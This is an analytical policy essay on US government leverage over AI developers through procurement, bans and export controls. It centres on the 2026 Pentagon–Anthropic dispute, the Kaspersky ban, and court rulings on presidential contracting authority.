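A company can escape any requirement in a federal contract by giving up the contract, so the government's influence depends partly on what the contract is worth. Sales to governments were probably around 1% of Anthropic's revenue in mid-2026. A ban can cost a company much more than that if contractors, banks and other customers also stop buying from it. Yet after the government tried to ban Anthropic in February 2026, the company's revenue grew to several times its earlier level by the fall.

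### How large are federal sales?

When Anthropic sued over the ban in March 2026, its executives gave a federal court sales figures. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, had expected sales to governments to reach an annual rate of more than $500 million in 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Existing and expected Pentagon contracts accounted for more than $150 million a year.

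Anthropic's revenue was changing so fast that the share of revenue at stake depends heavily on the date. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* put annualized revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) cites revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, or about $67 billion a year. The last row of the table uses a two-year Pentagon agreement from July 2025, worth at most $200 million.

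| Sales at stake per year | Share of $9 billion (end of 2025) | Share of $47 billion (May 2026) | Share of $67 billion (third quarter of 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All public-sector sales: $500 million | 5.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Pentagon sales: $150 million | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Pentagon agreement at its maximum: $100 million | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The 2025 column overstates the share, because it compares sales that Anthropic expected during 2026 with a total from before the year began. The third-quarter column may understate it, because civilian agencies' use of Claude has grown so fast that sales may have beaten the forecast. But even if sales were three times the forecast, they would be only about 2% of revenue. Anthropic also counts sales through cloud partners in full, which makes its total larger than it would be under some competitors' accounting. "Public sector" can include state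 and local governments, so the federal share is probably somewhat smaller.

The figures for OpenAI and Google are rougher. In mid-2025, the Pentagon gave each of them an award worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's award ran for about a year, and the Pentagon initially committed only about $2 million. The full $200 million would have been about 1.5% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion, and 0.05% of the about $400 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in that year.

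Google also sells the government ordinary cloud computing. It shares a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. If Google won a quarter of that over five and a half years, it would earn about $400 million a year, or 0.1% of Alphabet's revenue. Federal spending records can't establish how much any of these companies would lose, because a purchase made through a reseller or a cloud host may appear under the reseller's or host's name.

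The profit at stake is smaller than the revenue. Mowshowitz reports an adjusted operating margin of 11% for Anthropic's third quarter. At that margin, $500 million in annual federal sales would bring in $55 million in profit. The loss would probably be higher, since Anthropic would still have to pay to train its models. Still, a company that considered only direct federal profits might refuse a security requirement that cost it a few hundred million dollars a year.

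### Selling to the government for a dollar

Some federal sales have brought in almost no money. In August 2025, OpenAI offered its business version of ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year through OneGov, a GSA program that negotiates prices for the whole government. OpenAI would have collected $24 if all 24 of the government's largest agencies had accepted. Anthropic matched the price within a week, and Google then charged 47 cents.

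A company that refused a token-price deal would have given up very little income, but it would have lost the chance to get federal employees used to its product and charge more later. Prices have already started to rise. OpenAI's September 2026 agreement charges agencies half price, and Anthropic's October agreement also offers discounts instead of a token price. The government's influence over these companies may therefore grow as the introductory offers end.

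But agencies also grow more dependent on their suppliers. In 2024, ProPublica described how Microsoft had used a free offer to win federal business. After a series of hacks, Microsoft promised the Biden administration in 2021 that it would help improve agencies' security. It gave them upgraded security products free for a limited period and sent consultants to install them. When the period ended, agencies had to start paying or face the expense and disruption of replacing what they had just installed. Former Microsoft employees told ProPublica that the company had planned this. Microsoft said its only goal had been to answer an urgent request from the administration.

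An AI company could end up in a similar position if an agency builds its case-handling software around that company's model and tests every step with it. By the time the company charges full price, the agency may no longer be able to credibly threaten to leave.

### Kaspersky: a tiny customer with a loud voice

The government's order against Kaspersky shows how little direct sales to the government can matter. On September 13, 2017, the Department of Homeland Security issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01, which gave civilian agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky's products on their systems, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to begin it. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer, and the department worried about ties between Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and about Russian laws that could force the company to help spies. Kaspersky denied helping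 any government with espionage.

The department let Kaspersky respond in writing before making the directive final in December. That month, Congress banned Kaspersky's products from the whole federal government, effective October 1, 2018. Federal purchasing rules then barred contractors from supplying the products to the government or using them to produce work under a federal contract.

In its lawsuit, Kaspersky valued the federal government's active licenses at less than $54,000, about 0.03% of its US subsidiary's annual sales, so it clearly wasn't suing to keep that money. By its own account, its North American sales fell by 8% in 2017 and about a quarter in 2018, while its worldwide revenue kept growing.

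The directive was probably not the only reason Kaspersky lost business. News reports had already raised suspicions about the company, GSA had removed it from its approved lists in July 2017, and the retailer Best Buy stopped selling its products days before the directive. But Kaspersky lost far more business than its federal licenses were worth. Private customers cared about the government's judgment because a hidden route into their own computers would have endangered them too.

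On November 30, 2018, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled against Kaspersky, which had argued that Congress unconstitutionally singled it out for punishment without a trial. The court held that the ban was a reasonable way to protect federal networks, not a punishment. It did not decide whether the directive was lawful, because striking it down would not have helped Kaspersky while Congress's ban remained in force.

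Kaspersky stayed in the US market for several more years. It left in 2024, after the Commerce Department used a separate power over foreign technology to ban new sales to anyone in the country.

### The government's break with Anthropic

The 2026 dispute began over the terms on which the military could use Claude. According to the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024, and Anthropic's terms would have barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had not appeared to object, and had given Anthropic a top secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

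In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to operate lethal weapons by itself, and that a model used to monitor the population might gather far more than its users intended and break privacy laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Pentagon officials that he would respect a decision to use another supplier and would help with the switch.

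The Pentagon replied that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how to fight, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the official who led many of the talks, said Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call in real time for permission to make an exception. He also warned that a hostile company could tamper with a model the military relied on. Anthropic answered that it could not alter or switch off Claude once it was running on the military's classified systems. Michael did not dispute that in a later statement to the court.

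Events then moved quickly:

- On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, but also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make it provide Claude without limits.
- On February 26, Amodei publicly refused.
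- On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.
- On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

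The first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert the military's national security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress required challenges under the second law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

### Two courts disagree

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them in public, and that they had not given it a fair chance to respond. She canceled the designation under § 3252 and barred agencies from carrying out the president's ban. But the ruling did not give Anthropic a right to federal business. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free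 to select the AI vendor of its choice" (Weinger 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, deferring to the Pentagon on national security. Anthropic had argued that the 2018 law was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors, but the majority found that the law did not require bad intent. The majority judged "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology trade association that opposes the ruling. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that Congress had meant to stop people who subvert systems by deception. Henderson warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor could become a supply chain risk by being willing to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon considered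 unreasonable.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In October, the government's appeal of Lin's earlier injunction was still pending at the Ninth Circuit, according to Clearinghouse's archive entry *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

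For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its information systems, including those its contractors supply, while civilian agencies can still buy it. GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic in October, about a month after the company lost in the D.C. Circuit.

### What did the break cost Anthropic?

In March, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That was more than ten times the yearly Pentagon sales at risk. Most of the difference would have come from customers outside the government:

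| Customers | What Anthropic's executives reported or expected |
|---|---|
| Defense contractors and others who depend on the Pentagon | A possible loss of 50% to 100% of revenue from them |
| A partner working for the Food and Drug Administration | A switch to a rival model, with more than $100 million in expected sales lost |
| Financial institutions | Disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million in total |
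| One financial technology company | A contract cut from $10 million to $5 million |
| Businesses generally | Worried inquiries from more than 100 large customers |

Hegseth's announcement helped cause this alarm, although it had very little legal basis. In court, the government's lawyer conceded that the ban on all commercial dealings had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and agreed that a contractor could use Claude Code under an ordinary license to write software for a military system without violating the § 3252 designation. But law firms had already told government contractors to check where they used Anthropic's products and prepare alternatives. A contractor with a large Pentagon contract and a small Claude subscription had little reason to wait for a court to clarify the rules.

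Anthropic had reason to describe its losses as severe, because it needed to show serious harm to win an injunction. Rao's estimate also depended on how broadly customers interpreted the ban. Lin nevertheless considered the evidence concrete, and it included specific amounts and canceled deals.

Anthropic's later revenue makes the highest estimates of its loss look less serious. Its first-quarter revenue was $4.8 billion, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Mowshowitz reports that third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than three months earlier, which implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and a loss of $2 billion to $5 billion would be 4% to 10% of that. The same loss would have been 10% to 26% of revenue at the first quarter's pace of about $19 billion a year, so Anthropic's alarm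 in March is understandable.

This growth doesn't prove that the ban did no harm, since Anthropic might have grown even faster without it. Lin's injunction came less than a month after the ban, so nobody found out what six months of full enforcement would have done. But investors put $65 billion into the company that spring, at a valuation of $965 billion, which suggests that they did not expect the dispute to ruin it.

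Anthropic's reputation suffered with some customers and improved with others. Barbara Booth reported that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store on February 28, the day after the break. The dispute might have led consumers who disliked AI surveillance to download Claude, and banks that feared trouble with regulators to delay signing contracts. Anthropic still tells investors that the fight could do "significant reputational harm" whoever wins in court. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the company expects some customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

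### The government needed Claude too

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised the same concerns. But at the same meeting, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to force the company to supply it. The phase-out period also suggests that the Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately. A group of retired military leaders warned the court that the government's measures would damage readiness.

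The Pentagon kept negotiating after it called Anthropic a threat. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on the usage terms. Lin later cited the Pentagon's continued pursuit of work with Anthropic as evidence that it did not truly fear sabotage, and that pursuit is also evidence that the Pentagon wanted the product.

With four or five capable developers, an agency can punish one and buy from another. If all of them refused the same term, the agency would have to give up either the term or the most capable models, but it can avoid that choice if even one company accepts. This would help the government enforce a high security standard that one developer could already meet, and it would equally help the government get rid of a restriction that one developer was willing to drop.

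### Raising standards and lowering them

The Kaspersky and Anthropic cases differed in what the government objected to and in what the company could do about it:

| | Kaspersky | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Government's main complaint | Russia might use the software to spy | The company would not allow two military uses, and might interfere with its model |
| Way back in | None on offer | Accept all lawful uses |
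| Public-sector sales at stake | Less than $54,000 in federal licenses | More than $500 million a year expected |
| Business afterwards | North American sales fell sharply | Some deals fell through, but total revenue grew rapidly |
| Result in court | The company lost | One win and one loss, both still contested |

Kaspersky tried to raise its standards. In October 2017 it promised to let outsiders examine its source code, and in 2018 it announced that it would move much of its customer data processing from Russia to Switzerland. These were real changes, and pressure on its business was surely one reason for them. But the government had not asked for them and did not lift the ban in return, because Kaspersky's staff in Moscow would still have been subject to Russian law. Other companies learned from this that losing the government's trust was expensive, but they did not learn how to regain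 it.

An exclusion meant to improve an AI company's security would need to include clear conditions for readmission. For example, the Pentagon could announce that it would stop buying from any developer whose model weights a criminal gang could probably steal, say how it would test this, and readmit companies that passed. Losing Pentagon sales might not persuade a large developer to comply. The announcement would influence banks and hospitals more if they also had reason to fear weak security, as Kaspersky's customers did. Theft of the weights alone might not worry them much, but the same weaknesses could let an intruder tamper with the model they use.

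The government used exclusion to press Anthropic to drop its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two while it was still negotiating, and the ban that followed won no more concessions. Anthropic told the court that giving up the last two would undercut its "core identity". It could also afford to refuse, since by October it had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. A smaller developer that earned more of its revenue from defense might have given in.

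The government may have had more effect on companies that were watching. Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, told the court that the measures could "chill open deliberation" about the dangers of AI. A developer considering a new limit on military use now has to weigh the risk of a public fight and a supply chain designation, even if it expects to win some of the resulting lawsuits.

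The government can also get companies to lower a standard more easily than to raise one. A competitor can accept "all lawful uses" by signing a contract the same day, so the government can drop a company that refuses and lose only the time it takes to switch. Protecting model weights from a skilled attacker could take a developer years. If no supplier met a new security standard at first, the Pentagon would have to stop buying the best models or let every supplier keep selling while it improved its security. The Pentagon would probably let them keep selling, which would give each company less reason to hurry.

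## Could these powers lawfully be used to demand safety measures?

The government would need legal authority to set a new standard, even if it were willing to turn away developers that fell short. Suppose the White House proposed that agencies could buy an AI model only if the developer had secured its model weights and tested for catastrophic misuse, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer would have to do this for all its models, including those it never sold to the government.

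CISA could order a small part of the safety measures, and FedRAMP could require a little more. A president could try to impose the rest through federal contracts, but appeals courts disagree about how much a president can demand that way.

### What CISA could order

A binding operational directive has to protect federal information and systems, and under the U.S. Code it must implement FISMA's requirements and OMB's information security policies. OMB could write a new policy on AI models for CISA to carry out, but that policy would also have to concern information security.

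CISA can reasonably argue that its authority covers the weights of models that agencies use. A thief could run a stolen model privately, try thousands of hidden instructions until some worked, and use those against agencies that rely on the same model. CISA could therefore tell agencies to stop using a model unless its developer showed that the weights were well protected. The Kaspersky directive is a precedent for removing a product because of doubts about its supplier, although the D.C. Circuit never decided whether that directive was lawful. The argument is much weaker for a research model that no agency uses.

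CISA could not require most misuse testing, because a model could, for example, help a terrorist grow a virus without endangering any federal computer. CISA could plausibly require tests of whether a model leaks an agency's files when it reads a hidden instruction. Tests of hacking ability are a harder case, because attackers could use a skilled model against agencies. But they could do that whether or not agencies had bought the model, so CISA would struggle to explain how refusing to buy it protected federal systems.

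### What FedRAMP could require

FedRAMP's job is limited to the security of cloud services. It could probably still require an AI company to protect the master copy of any model the company runs for agencies, since a tampered copy could end up on the certified servers. FedRAMP would have to change its scope rule, but it probably wouldn't need a new law.

FedRAMP would have more trouble justifying a demand that companies protect models with no connection to the certified service, or test whether a model can help with biological weapons. If NIST finishes linking its guidance on misuse to its security controls, FedRAMP will be able to cite that work, but it would still have to explain how the tests relate to the security of a cloud service. FedRAMP's rules would not apply when an agency downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, because the agency isn't buying a cloud service.

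### What a president could put in contracts

The broadest of these powers comes from the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act. Congress passed it to give the government an "economical and efficient system" for buying things, and it lets the president issue policies that the president "considers necessary to carry out" the law. Judges disagree about whether promoting economy and efficiency is enough to justify a policy, or whether the policy must carry out a more specific part of the Act.

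The most helpful precedent for the proposal is the D.C. Circuit's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). In November 1978, President Carter ordered officials to set voluntary limits on wage and price increases for the whole economy. Companies with federal contracts worth more than $5 million had to certify that they were complying or risk losing the contract and becoming ineligible for others. The government expected the requirement to cover about $50 billion of purchases, or 65% to 70% of its procurement spending.

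Labor unions sued, and the court upheld the program by six votes to three. It found a "sufficiently close nexus" between the program and the goals of economy and efficiency, because lower inflation would reduce what the government paid. The majority stressed this link to likely savings and denied that it was writing "a blank check for the President to fill in at his will".

Carter's limits applied to a company's average prices, including what it charged private customers. *Kahn* therefore supports at least some contract conditions that reach beyond a company's federal work, and the AI proposal needs conditions of that kind. The D.C. Circuit has since become more lenient. In 2003 it upheld an order by President George W. Bush even though it acknowledged an obvious argument that the order might raise the government's costs.

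A president who relied on *Kahn* would still need to argue that the safety measures save the government money. Securing the weights of a model that agencies use could save them the cost of investigating a theft and switching suppliers. A biological attack would cost the government far more, but a judge might find it too remotely connected to the efficient purchase of office software. The Fourth Circuit took a stricter view in 1981, treating *Kahn*'s test as a limit that rules out "too attenuated" links.

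### The vaccine cases

In September 2021, President Biden used the Procurement Act to require contractors' employees to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Seven states and a construction trade group sued, and the Eleventh Circuit found the requirement likely unlawful in *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022).

The court held that the Act's statement of purpose does not itself give the president any power. The president can only direct officials to use powers that specific provisions give them. One such provision lets an agency impose restrictive conditions only as far as its own needs require or another law allows. The court concluded that an agency can specify what it wants to buy, even if that changes how a contractor operates, but that Congress had not authorized a general health standard for contractors' workers.

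The judges also applied the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorize the executive branch to use a power of vast economic and political significance. They pointed out that every unnecessary condition excludes companies that could have done the work, which conflicts with the Act's emphasis on open competition.

On this reasoning, an agency could demand that a model it buys be hard to steal or tamper with, if it explained why it needed that. It could probably also ask for misuse tests on that model, since it has some interest in what its own employees could do with the model. A demand to test models the agency will never use looks much more like the vaccine requirement. The proposal would affect far fewer people than the vaccine requirement did, but a court might well consider control over AI development a major question.

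The Fifth and Sixth Circuits also upheld orders blocking the vaccine requirement. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in April 2023 and held that the president had broad authority to impose it, according to Mayer Brown's *In Conflict with Earlier Decisions from 5th, 6th, and 11th Circuits* (2023). Eight months later, the Ninth Circuit vacated that opinion in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023) because Biden had rescinded the requirement and there was nothing left to decide. Judges in the Ninth Circuit can still find a vacated opinion persuasive but are no longer bound by it, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment.

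### The minimum wage cases

Biden also used the Act in April 2021 to order a $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers. In April 2024, the Tenth Circuit found the order sufficiently linked to economy and efficiency, according to Jackson Lewis' *Tenth Circuit Upholds Court's Refusal to Enjoin Federal Contractor Minimum Wage Hike*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2025.

In November 2024, the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *State of Nebraska v. Su* (2024). The majority held that Biden had exceeded the president's authority. It also faulted the Labor Department for failing to consider alternatives to the wage it set, according to *Ninth Circuit Panel Rejects EO 14026 Contractor Minimum Wage* (2024), an alert by Wiley Rein. The department asked the full court to reconsider the ruling and later to vacate it.

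The Fifth Circuit upheld the wage order in February 2025. It declined to extend the major questions doctrine to "proprietary, as opposed to regulatory, authority", according to Inside Government Contracts' *Fifth Circuit Adds New Wrinkle to Ongoing Fight* (2025). The judges thought the government deserved more freedom when it acted as a customer. That reasoning would have been very useful to a president writing AI safety terms. But the Trump administration rescinded the wage order, and the court vacated its opinion in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Biden $15 Contractor Wage Case as Moot* (2025).

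| Case | Requirement | Ruling | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AFL-CIO v. Kahn*, D.C. Circuit, 1979 | Wage and price limits | Lawful | The same court later became more lenient |
| *Georgia v. President*, Eleventh Circuit, 2022 | Vaccination | Likely unlawful | Biden rescinded the requirement in 2023 |
| *Mayes v. Biden*, Ninth Circuit, 2023 | Vaccination | Lawful | The court vacated its ruling |
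| *Bradford v. Department of Labor*, Tenth Circuit, 2024 | $15 wage | Probably lawful | The Supreme Court declined to hear it |
| *Nebraska v. Su*, Ninth Circuit, 2024 | $15 wage | Unlawful | The Labor Department asked the court to vacate it |
| *Texas v. Trump*, Fifth Circuit, 2025 | $15 wage | Lawful | The court vacated its ruling |

Before the vaccine and wage cases, the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* advised that courts would generally uphold such orders, sometimes even where the link to economy and efficiency was "attenuated". That prediction is no longer safe, because appeals courts have split. In February 2025, the reporter Daniel Wiessner counted at least four that read the Act narrowly and three that read it broadly. The Fifth Circuit vacated its wage ruling the following month.

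The outcome could therefore depend on where a developer sued. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, within the Ninth Circuit, and would probably prefer that court's reasoning in *Nebraska v. Su* to the D.C. Circuit's in *Kahn*. The government could also win in one region and lose in another. In the vaccine case, the Eleventh Circuit narrowed a nationwide injunction, so a ruling for one developer might leave the safety terms in force in other companies' contracts.

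### Conditions on what a company says

The Constitution also limits what the government can require of those it pays. Congress once required groups that received federal money to fight HIV/AIDS abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held 6–2 that this violated the First Amendment. The government can decide what it funds, but it can't use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded program.

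Even under this ruling, the First Amendment probably wouldn't stop the government from requiring developers to secure and test models it doesn't buy, because those requirements mainly regulate conduct, not speech. The government would still need authority from Congress. It would have more trouble making developers publicly endorse a view about AI risk, or dictating what their commercial models tell other customers. Developers would argue that a model's answers are protected speech, a question the Supreme Court hasn't settled.

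### The procedure for a new contract clause

A president who had the necessary authority could still lose in court by rushing the process. A purchasing rule that imposes significant costs on contractors normally has to be published in the Federal Register for public comment at least 60 days before it takes effect. The government can waive this requirement in urgent circumstances, but it then has to take comments afterwards. GSA introduced its AI clause this fall as a deviation from existing regulations. That method is faster, but it would be riskier for a demand as expensive and contentious as one for safety measures.

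*Nebraska v. Su* suggests that the agency writing the clause would also have to explain its choices. A developer would surely ask why the government needed tests of every model rather than only the ones it was buying. Saying that all powerful models are dangerous would not be enough. The agency might argue, for example, that a developer careless with its research models is likely to be careless with the ones it sells.

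An agency acting alone would find it even harder. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that the government most commonly buys AI as ordinary commercial software. In such purchases, agencies are generally supposed to use only terms that are customary in the market or required by a law or executive order. Few commercial customers ask a developer to test models they can't buy, so the agency would need a statute or a valid presidential order to demand such tests.

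### What would survive

The table gives a rough judgment of how each part of the proposal would fare:

| Demand | CISA directive | FedRAMP | Presidential order on contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the weights of models agencies use | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Test those models for weaknesses that expose agency data | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Test those models for catastrophic misuse | Mostly unlawful | Mostly unlawful | Possibly lawful |
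| Secure the weights of models never sold to agencies | Unlawful in most cases | Unlawful in most cases | Doubtful |
| Test models never sold to agencies for catastrophic misuse | Unlawful | Unlawful | Probably unlawful outside the D.C. Circuit, and doubtful there |

Congress could fix most of this by authorizing agencies to refuse to buy from a developer because of how it secures and tests any of its models. The Eleventh Circuit recognized that Congress can use purchasing to pursue wider goals, and cited a 1970 clean air law that bars the government from contracting with companies that have committed air pollution crimes. That law protects the public from pollution even if nothing is wrong with the products the government buys.

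Congress has already taken a partial step toward requiring safety measures in section 1513 of last year's defense act. A full requirement would have to cover civilian agencies as well as the Pentagon, and misuse as well as theft. It would also have to assign responsibility for writing the tests and checking the results, since neither CISA nor FedRAMP has that job now. Congress could conveniently add these powers when it renews the FedRAMP law, which expires in December 2027.

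Lawmakers could also copy the waivers in Carter's program. Officials could waive its rules if a product was essential to national security or public safety and had no other feasible source, or if enforcement might put the contractor out of business. A similar waiver would let an agency keep using a model it couldn't replace. It would need a strict time limit, or every large supplier would ask for a waiver.

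### Is purchasing a good way to regulate AI?

Supporters can point to the speed of this approach. FedRAMP changed its timetable for vulnerability rules within six days of CISA's patching directive, while Congress can take years to pass a law. The government already has contracting officers, assessors and standard clauses, and sellers who want the business have a reason to cooperate. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* adds that a purchaser can turn legal and policy goals into technical requirements early enough to influence how a company designs a military system.

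Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) notes that the Pentagon is the government's biggest technology buyer and that its contract requirements can become de facto rules beyond military systems. This is more likely if a company sells all its customers the same product. Separate government versions of ChatGPT and Claude make it easier to limit a contract's effects to government products.

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who criticized GSA's neutrality terms, opposes what she calls "regulation by contract". She argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that contracts lack the public debate and durability of laws and bind only the companies that sign them. Her main example is the agreement OpenAI announced with the Pentagon in February, hours after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved against Anthropic. The parties negotiated it in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive,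 Sam Altman, later called it "rushed".

After a public backlash, Altman announced contract amendments on social media. One was a promise that OpenAI's system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Tillipman warned that the word "intentionally" might leave room for surveillance that is a by-product of another task. The public could not judge how strong the promise was without seeing the full contract.

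She also doubts that a company could enforce such a promise. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that objects to how the government uses its product usually has to keep working and seek money later. This would matter less under the AI safety proposal, because the government would be enforcing terms against the developer and could stop buying. The lack of public debate would matter more, because officials would be deciding how private laboratories should work on products for everyone else.

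Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, made a related argument the day before the government banned Anthropic. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* (2026) gives his view that Congress should settle the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons, rather than leaving them to pressure from the executive branch or private contract terms.

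Defenders of using federal purchasing to set safety rules could reply that Congress can write the conditions itself, as it did with the clean air law. That would answer much of the complaint about accountability and make the rules harder to reverse. Presidents have abandoned the vaccine requirement, the $15 wage and the Biden administration's main memorandum on buying AI, each within a few years of its introduction. A developer that expects the next president to cancel a rule has good reason to delay expensive work to comply with it, although one that has already built a more secure facility is unlikely to tear it down.

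The government can also use its purchasing power to weaken safety measures. In January, Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts within 180 days, and to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. A law that set minimum safety conditions could stop officials from negotiating them away, but a president could revoke a presidential order that did the same.

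Even a well-written purchasing law would not bind a developer that chose not to sell to the government. The D.C. Circuit wrote in *Kahn* that companies wanting federal business must meet the government's terms, but "others need not". The leading American developers currently want that business, but this limit would matter if a developer gave up its federal sales to avoid the cost of protecting its weights, or if the most dangerous model came from a foreign company that had never sold to an agency.

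### Pre-release access and export controls

In 2026 the government also used two powers that don't depend on being a customer. One was the voluntary program in President Trump's June executive order. The order, as published in the Federal Register, calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* reports that the original proposal was 90 days.

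Unlike FedRAMP, this program reaches a model before anybody buys it. But the order covers hacking ability, not help with biological weapons, and it rules out using this part as authority for mandatory licensing. J. Benton Heath argued in Just Security that a compulsory system would have needed an existing or new statute, and that the courts would quickly have blocked it without one.

Then, on June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) reports that nobody could use either model for 18 days. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign. Losing federal customers would have cost Anthropic about 1% of its revenue, while the export controls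 took its most advanced models away from everyone.

Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic had made such requests very hard to refuse. The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the program "voluntary" in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on the day OpenAI announced the restrictions.

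According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration reportedly finished the program's rules in early August but was still keeping them secret in mid-October. Tillipman's complaint about contracts applies more strongly here, since GSA at least published drafts of its AI clause and took comments. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the program also leaves out open models and relies on cooperation from developers, which makes it a poor tool for dealing with Chinese laboratories.

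Export controls can stop a release, but they are badly suited to routinely checking how a company guards its weights, because withdrawing a popular model is too drastic a response to a flaw like a weak password. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. In such a law, Congress could directly require developers to secure their weights and test for misuse, whether or not they sell to the government.
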